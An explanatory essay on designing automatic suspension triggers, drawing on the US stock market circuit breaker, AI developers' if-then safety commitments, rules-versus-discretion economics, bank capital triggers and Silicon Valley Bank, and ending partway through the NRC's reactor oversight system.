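# Designing automatic trigger rules for suspending technology deployment under competition

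## What a suspension trigger is

A suspension trigger is a rule, set in advance, that stops a specified activity when a specified measurement crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges in the United States have had one since 1988, which stops trading on all of them if share prices fall far enough in a single day. Since late 2023, several AI developers have published similar policies, under which they would hold back a model if tests showed that it had a dangerous ability and the protections against that danger were not ready. The alternative is discretion, which means deciding whether to stop as each case arises.

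A complete rule has seven parts. The indicator is the quantity to be measured, such as a test score, an incident count or a bank's capital ratio, and the threshold is the value at which the trigger fires. The measurer is whoever takes the reading. The action is what stops, and for whom. The clock is the set of time limits: when the rule applies, how soon the stop must follow the reading, and how long the stop lasts. An override is a decision by a named authority to continue although the trigger has fired. The restart condition is what someone must show before the activity may resume. If rule-writers leave a part blank, somebody has to decide it at the time, which brings back some of the discretion that the rule was supposed to remove.

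### The seven parts in the US circuit breaker

The market-wide circuit breaker, the rule that halts American stock trading, is short enough to examine in full. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) lists the rule's three levels in its *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024).

| Level | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | From 9:30 a.m. until 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
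| 1 | 7% | All trading halts for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 2 | 13% | All trading halts for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20% | All trading halts for the rest of the day | All trading halts for the rest of the day |

The indicator is the day's fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers compared it with other indices and with tradable products that follow them. The group rejected the products because the price of a single product can jump for reasons unrelated to the index. In December 2020, a burst of orders moved the price of one large fund that tracks the S&P 500 from about $365 to $378 and most of the way back in less than a second. NYSE gave this example in a filing that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, published as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New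 York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021).

A private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates the index for the exchanges, separately in New Jersey, Chicago and London. NYSE conceded in the filing that the index had no completely independent backup and remained a single point of failure. S&P Dow Jones Indices replied that it intended to set up a separate calculation under an independent body.

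The action applies to almost everyone in the market. When the breaker fired four times in March 2020, more than 9,000 securities and about 900,000 series of options stopped trading. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, requires them under *6121. Trading Halts Due to Extraordinary Market Volatility* to stop trading the same shares away from the exchanges, so sellers cannot avoid the halt that way. A little trading did get through, about 4,400 contracts, because the Chicago futures exchange halted trading manually about a minute after each breach.

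Levels 1 and 2 can each fire only once a day, so after a halt at 7%, trading doesn't halt again until the index is down 13%. The baseline also resets every evening, so a market that lost 6% a day for a week would never trip the breaker.

The rule has almost no provision for an override. Under an earlier version, reproduced by the legal blog BrokeAndBroker, the exchange "shall halt trading in all stocks", and NYSE's filing describes no official with the power to keep the market open after a breach. After the halts of March 2020, three of which came within six minutes of the opening bell, a task force considered three ways to let trading continue early in the day. The rule could start at 9:45, use a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes, or wait for a 13% fall if the futures market had already fallen 7%. The task force rejected all three because the first minutes are often the most volatile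 and traders had got used to a simple and certain rule.

Restarting depends mostly on the passage of time, and nobody has to show that the panic is over. The rule sets a minimum halt of 15 minutes and no maximum, after which each exchange reopens its shares by auction under its own procedures. On two of NYSE's sister exchanges, if an auction cannot produce a price within preset limits, the system widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. After a Level 3 halt, trading resumes the next trading day.

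The mechanism triggers as its designers intended. On 16 March 2020 the index fell past the 7% threshold one second after the market opened, and trading halted without anyone having to deliberate. It is harder to say whether the halts did any good. NYSE concluded that they had calmed the market. When the SEC made the rule permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), it called the evidence on volatility inconclusive and found no apparent harm. Prices did swing less after the halts, but they normally swing less as the morning goes on, and three of the four halts came so soon after the opening that there was little earlier trading to compare with.

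The exchanges took several attempts to set the thresholds. They wrote the first version after the crash of October 1987 and set it in points of the Dow Jones index: a fall of 250 points stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 stopped it for two. Those falls equalled 12% and 19% of the index in 1988, but only about 4.5% and 7% by the middle of 1996. The rule had become stricter without anyone deciding that it should, because share prices had risen while the thresholds stayed the same. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, which was too little. On 27 October 1997 the breaker stopped trading for the first time, at a fall of 4.54%, and then closed the market for the day at about 7%. SEC staff later noted that the market had fallen as far as 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. The industry considered the episode a false alarm, meaning a stop when the activity was safe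 enough to continue, and moved to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%.

Then on 6 May 2010 the market dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering the breaker. Regulators treated this as close to a miss, the opposite error, in which the rule fails to stop an activity that is too dangerous to continue. The present levels date from 2012 and are between the two earlier settings.

### Stopping, escalating, demanding safeguards

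People use the word "trigger" for rules that do quite different things, and two of them need not stop anything.

An escalation rule requires a review when a threshold is crossed. For example, under the stock market circuit breaker terms that the SEC approved in 2022, a market fall of more than 5% obliges the exchanges to review the event and consider whether the breaker needs changing, while trading continues. An AI company has a rule of this kind if a worrying test result must go to its board, which then decides what to do. Escalation causes little disruption, so the threshold can be low without false alarms doing much damage. But people still have to decide whether to stop, and they do so under whatever commercial pressure exists at the time.

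The other kind of trigger is a rule that demands safeguards. Once a measurement crosses the threshold, work may continue only if the required protections are in place. The rule therefore needs a second measurement, of whether the protections are good enough, and the outcome can depend heavily on who makes it. Everyone may agree that a capability test result has crossed the threshold, yet work may continue because the company judges its own safeguards to be sufficient.

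Circuit breakers, escalation rules and safeguards rules differ in what happens the day after the reading if nobody makes a decision. A circuit breaker has stopped trading, while an escalation rule lets the activity continue. A safeguards rule can be drafted so that work waits until someone certifies the protections, or so that it continues until someone finds them inadequate. It works as a suspension trigger only if work has to wait.

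### If-then commitments

Most of the rules that AI developers have written for themselves demand safeguards and are usually called if-then commitments. They are promises that if an AI model shows a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place or work stops. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gave a detailed early account of how one would operate. He credited the term to another paper and dated the first company policies to late 2023. He had worked on the idea that year with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies concerned, and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

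In Karnofsky's worked example, the "if" is a tripwire capability, meaning an ability dangerous enough to call for strong and possibly costly protections. Here, the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (say, more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He pictured someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky added that in practice this probably means pausing development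 earlier, when warning signs appear.

This rule has a much weaker indicator than the circuit breaker, which uses the publicly available S&P 500. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle the weapons question, because it would mean asking novices to build and release a weapon. Developers instead use easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on those is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the rule takes effect when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived. Even so, he thought developers would probably never be able to rule out completely that a given model had crossed the tripwire.

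The example also includes a restart condition, since work may resume once the safeguards exist. Under the company policies of the time, each company did its own measuring and intended to add outside audits. The example sets no time limits. It doesn't specify how often to test or how many days may pass between a bad result and a stop.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for which capabilities should have triggers. The danger should be plausible, fairly near, hard to guard against, and very large, which Karnofsky defines as a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. A danger with an easy fix needs no trigger, because the developer can apply the fix as soon as the risk looks at all likely. His six candidates are two kinds of help with chemical and biological weapons, two kinds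 of help with cyber operations, mass persuasion, and the automation of AI research. He proposes matching each with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. If a model passed it, no better test would be available to show that the model was safe, so the developer should arguably act on the strong possibility that it had the capability.

The company policies of 2024 differed in how firmly they committed companies to stopping when a trigger condition was met. As Karnofsky described them, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework barred the release of models whose risk after safeguards was rated above "medium", and further development of those rated above "high". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing as needed until its safeguards caught up. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was looser. If a model reached a threshold before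 the protections were ready, the company would either put work on hold "or implement additional protocols".

At the AI summit in Seoul, a wider group of sixteen companies gave governments a version of the promise, which the British government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep the risk below them. The commitments were voluntary, and the companies would define the thresholds themselves, with input from governments and others.

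### What competition adds

Stock exchanges compete with one another, but the circuit breaker makes them all stop at the same moment, so no exchange gains an advantage, as NYSE noted in its filing with the SEC. An AI developer that stops under its own rule has no such protection. It immediately loses sales and time, while the benefit, a lower chance of disaster, goes to everybody, including the rivals that kept working, and may disappear if they continue.

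The benefit of a suspension depends partly on leakage, the share of the suspended activity that moves to rivals who have not stopped. If a developer that serves a third of a market suspends its product, and nine tenths of its customers switch to competitors whose products are just as risky, total risky activity falls by one thirtieth, while the developer loses all of its sales. If the competitors are less careful than the developer, the danger may increase.

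Karnofsky accepted that this is a serious weakness. He thought complete enforcement would be extremely hard, and that incomplete enforcement could leave responsible developers tied to their commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead. He did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and he expected more competitors as any given capability became cheaper to build. He thought regulation, and probably international coordination, would have to follow. Until then, he suggested, a firm could include an escape clause that lets it drop the commitment if someone who does not observe it is close to building a more capable model. The clause limits what a firm can lose by stopping, but the stop lasts only while such rivals are well behind, and the firm itself judges how close they are unless the rule names someone else.

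## When to bind the decision in advance

According to the survey *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, the general case for rules suffered until 1977 from the objection that a person who is free to choose can do whatever a rule would have required, or something better if the facts turn out differently. By this reasoning, promising in advance to stop a technology looks like a pure loss, because anyone with the power to stop it can wait for the test results and decide then.

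There are three separate arguments for binding the decision in advance anyway. The first is time inconsistency, which affects even a well-informed regulator who wants only what is good for society. The second is lopsided incentives, which arise when the person deciding would bear the losses from a suspension but escape most of the harm from continued deployment. The third is pressure, which affects well-meaning officials who have to decide while people who would lose money are lobbying them.

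### Time inconsistency

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that making the best decision at every moment can produce a bad policy, even if everyone agrees on the goal and the policymaker knows exactly what each action will do. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan today but stops being the best once people have acted on it.

In their flood-plain example, society would prefer that nobody build houses on a certain flood plain. Once the houses are there, though, the government does better to protect them with dams and levees. People who know this build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams. If people believed the government would refuse to protect them, they wouldn't live there, and the government would never have to refuse.

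Kydland and Prescott did not blame policymakers for being "stupid or evil". Once the houses are there, the official is right to build the dams. The mistake is in the expectation that led people to build the houses, and by then it is too late to change that expectation. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) points out that the problem can arise even in a society of identical households, so it does not require a conflict of interests.

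A two-period version shows what discretion leaves out. People act (x₁), the government sets a policy (π₂), and people act again (x₂). Social welfare is S. A government that decides at the time takes x₁ as given and picks π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could commit itself would add another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The part before the multiplication sign is how much people's early behaviour responds to the policy they expect, and the part in brackets is what a change in that behaviour is worth to society. If either is zero, discretion does as well as any rule.

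The United States has tried something close to the flood-plain rule. In 1982, Congress made some stretches of coast ineligible for federal flood insurance, infrastructure money and disaster aid. Druckenmiller, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Development Incentives in Risky Areas Promotes Climate Adaptation*, compared this land with similar land outside the programme. They found building density 83% lower inside the designated areas and 37% higher next to them, according to Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication. So people seem to build less where they expect less federal help. But the law also withdrew subsidies that people would have received before any flood, so this isn't a clean test of commitment. The extra building next to the designated areas is a kind of leakage, although the researchers say the policy steered people to less risky places.

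### A worked example

The same thing can happen between a regulator and an AI developer. The numbers here are invented and could be in billions of dollars.

| Event | Cost to the firm | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| The firm installs safeguards | 3 | 3 |
| The regulator suspends the product after users have come to depend on it | 10 | 9 |
| The firm deploys without safeguards and nobody stops it | 0 | 8 |

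The firm first decides whether to install safeguards. It then deploys its product, users build their work around it, and the regulator learns whether the safeguards exist.

Suppose the regulator has discretion and finds that the product has no safeguards. Society would lose 9 if the regulator suspended the product and 8 if it let the product run, so the regulator lets it run. The firm can predict this, so it skips the safeguards. Society loses 8, although spending 3 on safeguards would have prevented the harm.

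Now suppose a binding rule requires suspension whenever safeguards are missing. Skipping the safeguards costs the firm 10 and installing them costs 3, so it installs them. Society loses 3, and the regulator never has to suspend anything.

If a trigger wrongly fires with probability q on a firm that has installed its safeguards, society's expected loss is 3 + 9q. That is below the loss of 8 under discretion as long as q is below 5/9, or about 56%. More generally, if H is the harm, S the cost of safeguards and D the loss to society from a suspension, the rule does better than discretion while q is below (H − S)/D. The rule does better here even when q is 1/2, because safeguards cost little compared with the harm. If they cost 6 instead of 3, the limit on q falls to 2/9.

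The result depends on several assumptions:

- Safeguards remove all of the harm. If they remove only half, society still loses 4 whenever the product stays up. The total becomes 3 + 4(1 − q) + 9q, and the rule wins only while q is below 1/5.
- False alarms are independent of the safeguards, so a firm with better protections faces the same q. If firms that test more carefully also set off more alarms, the rule gives them a reason to test less.
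- The rule never misses a firm without safeguards. If it misses with probability m, the firm installs safeguards only if 3 + 10q is less than 10(1 − m), which means that q and m must add up to less than 0.7. Above that, the firm skips the safeguards and the rule is worse than discretion, because it turns some losses of 8 into losses of 9.
- The firm believes that the regulator will follow the rule.
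- There is no leakage to equally unsafe rivals. Even if there is, the threat of losing 10 still works on any firm that the rule covers.

Discretion fails in this example because suspending an unsafe product after users depend on it does more harm to society (9) than leaving it in use (8). If the regulator could act before users depended on the product, when suspension would do a harm of only 2, it would suspend an unsafe product without any rule. The firm would know this and install the safeguards.

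A regulator that expects to deal with many firms could instead suspend the first offender, accepting a loss of 9 rather than 8, so that later firms take the threat seriously. Each firm that then installs safeguards reduces society's loss by 5. But this works only if firms expect later officials to be just as tough, and each of those officials will face the same temptation to let the product run.

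### Lopsided costs and pressure

The regulator in the example wants what is best for society. A firm that decides for itself, as AI developers do under their voluntary policies, considers only its own gains and losses. Suppose its share of the harm is a quarter, or 2. It won't pay 3 for safeguards to avoid a loss of 2, let alone lose 10 by stopping. Its plan today matches its choice tomorrow, so there is no time inconsistency, but both are bad for everyone else.

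This is a good reason for someone outside the firm to set a limit, but not yet a reason to bind whoever sets it, as a model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) shows. In the model, a firm scales up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad. The firm can learn which by scaling up or by waiting, but it cannot scale back down. It bears less of the harm than society does, or collects more than its share of the gains, and it may know things the regulator doesn't.

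The best policy Koh and Sanguanmoo found is a cap on scale at each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. A firm that goes slower than the cap allows does so because it sees some value in caution, and society benefits from that too. The cap gives the best worst-case result across everything the firm might know or want. Among the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would still have reason to follow later, so the regulator doesn't need to be bound in advance.

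Koh and Sanguanmoo's model differs from the worked example. Their firm chooses only how fast to scale, so it has no safeguards to skip if it expects a lenient regulator. Their regulator rules only on the next increase and never has to withdraw a product that people already depend on. A regulator that approves a release in small steps, while stopping is still easy, therefore has less need for a binding rule.

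Lobbying pressure is a less formal argument for binding the decision in advance, but the same numbers illustrate it. A firm facing suspension would spend up to 10 to avoid it. If spending 2 on lobbying reliably wins a waiver, lobbying is cheaper than safeguards, and the firm will lobby. Its users have a reason to help. Most of the people who would be harmed don't know it yet, so they are unlikely to organise.

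If a rule is written in advance, the argument over it happens before firms know whose product will cross the threshold. Kydland and Prescott suggested a way to keep decisions early, in which Congress would legislate rules for taxes, spending and money that took effect only after two years. They thought this delay would make discretion "all but impossible". They also wanted rules simple enough that anyone could see when an official departed from them.

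Firms can also lobby over the drafting, and a weak rule may be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a game-theoretic model of AI development, includes cases in which regulation harms both the technology and its developers. In other cases, developers would pay to be regulated, because regulation holds each of them to an agreement they want but could not otherwise enforce. Firms therefore do not always lobby for a weak rule.

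Another remedy for pressure is to give the decision to an official whom lobbyists and politicians cannot easily remove. Many governments have done this by making their central banks independent, while leaving them a good deal of discretion. But independence does not address time inconsistency. The regulator in the worked example was under no pressure and still let the unsafe product run.

### The case for discretion

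Rule-writers can provide only for dangers they have thought of. A trigger based on a model's answers to biology questions will not fire when the model becomes good at breaking into computer networks. Time inconsistency is also a weaker argument for binding the decision in advance when the danger is unforeseen. A firm cannot prepare for a specific danger that nobody has imagined, so its early behaviour doesn't depend on whether it expects a stop. The extra term in Kydland and Prescott's equation is then zero, and an official who decides at the time does at least as well as any rule. The exception is general precautions, such as being able to withdraw a product quickly, which a firm might take if it expected the regulator to be strict about unforeseen dangers.

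A rule can also go wrong when conditions change but its thresholds don't, as happened with the stock market circuit breaker when share prices rose.

Even when the danger is familiar, the rule may be too broad or too narrow. Suppose that in the example, deploying without safeguards would cost society only 1 instead of 8 for a fraction p of products. A rule that treats all products alike costs 3 every time. A regulator with discretion never suspends, so the average cost is 8 − 7p. The rule is better while p is below 5/7, or about 71%. If nearly all products are harmless, the rule wastes money on most of them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), which models a development race, also found that punishing risk-taking unconditionally can lead to outcomes that society doesn't want.

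Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished them by whether the content of the law is settled before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard. "Do not release a model that scores above 60% on this test" is a rule. Under a standard such as "Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk", the developer finds out exactly what the law means when an official or a court applies it.

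Kaplow argued that rules typically cost more to write than standards, while standards tend to cost more to use, because people have to work out what the law requires and someone has to judge each case. Rules therefore suit decisions that come up often. If a rule costs 100 to write, and each decision under a standard costs an extra 2, the rule recovers its cost after 50 decisions. Few companies build the most capable AI models, and each new model may raise different questions, so on cost alone a standard could be the better choice for a danger that seldom arises.

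Kaplow also argued that when people can cheaply find out how a rule applies to what they are planning, they are more likely to behave as the law intends than under a standard whose content is decided after they act. This matters for AI because a developer has to build safeguards before release, and learning afterwards what counted as adequate is too late to affect that model.

Kaplow distinguished when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. A rule can contain detailed exceptions, so one that is too broad does not necessarily call for discretion. If the drafters can foresee the cases where it would go wrong, they can write the exceptions in advance, though this takes extra work.

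### A default stop with an override

A rule set in advance can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as a suspension trigger does. *Rules vs. Discretion*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, distinguishes this kind of rule from a fixed one, such as "no flood relief, period". A suspension rule can also let officials order a stop when the trigger has not fired, which helps with dangers that nobody foresaw.

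Letting officials continue after the trigger has fired is riskier, but there is a formal case for it. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2016) studied someone who knows more than the supervisor and always wants to go further than is best, much like a developer eager to release a product. The supervisor can pay for an audit that shows what the developer knows. If audits are cheap enough, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause. The developer may do as it likes below the threshold, but to go beyond it must ask for an audit and may then do whatever the audit shows to be efficient. Halac and Yared found that when audits cost more, it can be better to require them only for intermediate actions.

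International trade already works in a similar way. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how a government may set any tariff below a negotiated cap but must verify that circumstances justify going above it.

In both cases, the override depends on someone being able to check the claim. That may be impossible for AI if Karnofsky was right about the limits of capability tests. When an audit cannot settle the question, whether to override the rule is again a matter of discretion.

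The grounds for an override matter as much as who decides it. If the regulator in the worked example may override the rule whenever suspension would do more harm than good, it will always let the product run, because society would lose 9 from suspension and only 8 from letting it run. The firm will then skip the safeguards, and society will again lose 8. An override should therefore require evidence that the reading was wrong or that the safeguards work. The loss from suspension cannot be a reason, because the rule exists to keep that loss from deciding the matter.

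A narrower override can help. If q is 20%, society's expected loss under the rule is 4.8. A review that finds half of the false alarms in time to prevent suspension reduces the loss to 3.9. But if firms come to expect the reviewer to also excuse 80% of real breaches, they lose only 2 on average by skipping safeguards, so they will skip them.

### What a designer can check

A designer can start by trying to describe the dangerous case in advance. A rule is probably worth writing if two people who know the technology would describe the case in much the same way and expect it to arise more than once. A foreseeable danger that is expected only once may also justify a rule if the harm would be very large. If the designer can write only "something unexpected", an official with the power to stop the activity will be more useful than a trigger.

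The measurement has to be good enough to act on. The designer can try it on past cases, count the errors and put rough values into (H − S)/D. If the estimated rate of false alarms is well below the result, the rule can tolerate some error in the estimates. The designer should also check that firms would still rather install safeguards than go without them and hope the measurement misses the problem. If the measurement fails either test, the designer can still use it to refer cases to a board or a regulator for review.

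Irreversible harm strengthens the case for stopping early, because an official who waits for proof may act too late to prevent it. The designer should find the last point at which a stop would still work and set the trigger to fire by then, since even a binding rule can't help after that. For an AI model, that point could be the day before the developer publishes its weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

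Finally, the designer can ask who will make the decision and what they would lose by stopping. Pressure to go ahead is predictable if the test result will arrive just before a planned launch, if the official's budget or the manager's bonus depends on that launch, or if many users will already rely on the product. When none of this is true and little would be lost by stopping, discretion may work well.

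## How regulators have done with triggers and with judgement

American bank regulators relied mainly on judgement until 1991, when Congress gave them a trigger. Two waves of bank failures have tested the trigger since.

### Banks before the trigger

A bank's capital is the value of what it owns minus what it owes. Losses use up capital, and once it is gone the bank cannot repay all its depositors. The American government insures most deposits, so it pays much of the shortfall. The owners of a bank with no capital left may take large risks, because they keep any winnings and the government bears most of the losses.

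By the early 1980s, hundreds of savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, were in this position. They had lent for decades at fixed rates, and then interest rates rose. Their regulator responded with forbearance, choosing not to act on known breaches. Between 1980 and 1982 it also cut the minimum capital requirement from 5% to 3%, so fewer associations were in breach. Many insolvent ones stayed open and grew. Curry and Shibut (2000), in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, estimated the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

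Supervisors of ordinary banks were also slow to act forcefully. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the audit agency of Congress, covers 72 banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards. In about half of them, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the causes of the shortage. Regulators had a wide range of actions available but preferred to work informally with the banks. GAO judged that they could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, but regulators chose where to use them, so those banks may already have been different.

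The auditors proposed a "tripwire system" that would force regulators to act on specific unsafe practices. Later that year, Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) Improvement Act. According to GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007), the Act's provisions were a response to weak oversight during the crisis of the 1980s. But Congress tied the mandatory actions to capital rather than to unsafe practices. The Act required regulators to set standards for management, pay and loan quality, and a 1994 amendment let them decide how and when to enforce those standards.

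Regulators call the capital rule prompt corrective action. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives its thresholds as they stood at the time. The first ratio in the table compares capital with the bank's assets after weighting them for risk, and the second uses assets without the weights. A bank that fails either one drops into the lower category. (There is a third ratio, which works in the same way.)

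| Category | Risk-based capital | Leverage capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No mandatory action |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Stricter measures, which can include dismissing managers |
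| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

### The capital trigger in the financial crisis

The rule rarely applied until 2007, because few banks were failing. GAO followed all 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010, and found that 270 failed. Of the rest, when the period ended, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and 30 were open and out of trouble. Another 25 banks failed without ever crossing the threshold.

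Congress wanted the rule to protect the insurance fund, but it did this badly. All 270 of the failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks the rule had missed. When GAO adjusted for the banks' condition before they failed, the rule seemed to reduce losses by one to three percentage points, but a difference that small could be chance.

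This comparison includes only banks that failed, so it leaves out the rule's most likely successes: the 46 banks that dissolved cheaply, the 30 that recovered, and any that raised capital early to stay clear of the threshold. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital for that reason. But nobody can say how many of those banks would have survived without the rule.

Much of the problem was timing. Nearly half of the banks failed after two quarters or less below the threshold, since capital tends to fall only after other things have gone wrong. Supervisors had often known about the trouble for much longer. Of 252 banks that failed from 2008 onwards, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list within the two years before failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. In many cases regulators used that time badly, either taking no enforcement action or acting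 only in the last days before the capital rule applied or the bank failed.

The supervisors' own ratings could also be late. Examiners score each bank from 1 (best) to 5, and a 3 is supposed to mark the start of trouble. But 65% of the failed banks that GAO reviewed skipped that stage, typically going from a satisfactory 2 to a 4 in a single quarter.

So the trigger usually fired too late to save money, while supervisors often had the warning in time but did not consistently act on it. There is little sign that regulators ignored the trigger once it fired. An evaluation by the central bank's inspector general, Federal Reserve OIG (2011), found that regulators had applied the rule appropriately, and blamed the disappointing results on the rule's reliance on capital and the speed of the downturn. Federal regulators also told GAO that the rule had helped state officials close banks when those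 officials were under heavy pressure to hold off. The argument for binding decisions in advance predicts this kind of help, though the evidence here is the regulators' own account.

Regulators would have been wrong to close every bank that worried them, because most banks on the FDIC's problem list at any one time were not about to fail. The list had 860 banks in September 2010, and 157 banks failed in all of that year.

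### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let a bank leave such losses out of its capital if it intends to hold the bonds until they mature. SVB's capital therefore looked healthy. At the end of 2022, its parent company's main capital ratio was 12%, above the average for banks of similar size, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

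On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and would try to raise new capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, a quarter of the bank's deposits and almost three times its capital (Federal Reserve OIG, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank*, 2023). Requests for another $100 billion followed on 10 March, and California's regulator closed the bank. SVB still met the rule's definition of well capitalised, so the capital trigger had not fired. Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days later, also met the definition. The FDIC first estimated the cost of SVB's failure at $20 billion and later revised it to $16.1 billion.

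Examiners had foreseen much of this. In 2021 they gave SVB 19 formal findings, six about liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers want it) or risk management, and described its liquidity practices as below expectations. They did not lower its overall rating until August 2022. An informal enforcement action they began in July 2022 was still unfinished when the bank failed eight months later. By then SVB had three times as many open concerns as the average bank in its supervisory group.

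The Federal Reserve (2023) conceded that its supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". It found that they did not fully appreciate how vulnerable Silicon Valley Bank had become as it grew, and that they did too little about the weaknesses they did find. A trigger is most useful against the second failing. It may also help with the first if it is based on a simple measure such as growth, because it would then fire even if nobody understood the danger.

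Federal Reserve officials defended their discretion, telling GAO that examiners needed to tailor their work to each bank and that specific criteria would leave them little flexibility when new risks emerged. The argument has some merit, but SVB's main risks were old ones, including the interest rate risk that had ruined the savings and loan associations. The Federal Reserve's procedures told examiners to weigh the number of open concerns at a bank without telling them how many were too many, and GAO thought this vagueness could have contributed to the delay.

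The FDIC's recommendations to Signature Bank on liquidity stayed open from 2018 until the bank failed, and the FDIC took enforcement action the day before the failure. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider tougher action whenever a concern remains open at the end of an examination cycle. Under that procedure, they would have considered it for Signature in 2019, but they could still have decided against it.

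GAO wanted Congress to go further and add triggers based on things other than capital, such as exposure to interest rates. In 2011 it had asked regulators to look at the idea. They set up a working group and decided not to recommend it, although Federal Reserve officials later admitted that they had not carefully considered the pros and cons. FDIC officials objected that the public might see such triggers as restrictions on lending, and that the factors that mattered in past crises might not matter in the next one.

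Some evidence bears on the second objection. In its 2011 review, GAO used warning signs that researchers had identified in the 1990s, including bad loans and unstable funding, to build a statistical model of the later crisis. As of early 2008, the model gave banks that later failed without triggering the capital rule an average 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with about 3% for healthy banks. The same warning signs were useful in two quite different crises, but GAO fitted the model's weights to the later one, so its estimates were not true forecasts.

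Regulators have powers to act on poor management and other problems that capital levels don't reflect, but they rarely use the ones that the 1991 Act created. GAO reported in 2024 that the FDIC had used them to escalate a concern only three times since January 2018, and the Federal Reserve not at all. GAO notes that Congress had not acted on its proposal by February 2026, and that the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures for escalating concerns that August.

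### A reactor and an unissued order

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, moved towards triggers in 2000. Until then, its managers scored each plant from 1 to 3 in four broad areas every year or two and kept a separate watch list of the worst performers. Plant owners and outside critics complained that the scores were subjective and slow to change.

The new system combines two kinds of evidence. Plants report numerical indicators, such as how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. That indicator changes from green to white after more than three unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation, to yellow after more than six, and to red after more than 25. Inspectors' findings are also coloured, by how much the problem adds to the estimated risk of damage to the reactor core. A table called the action matrix then converts the colours into a response. A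 plant with only green results gets the basic inspections. As the colours worsen, the plant gets more inspections and answers to more senior officials, and in the last of the five columns it is not allowed to operate. Most of the matrix is therefore an escalation rule, but the system leaves room for judgement because analysts have to estimate the risk of each finding and senior officials can approve a departure from the table.

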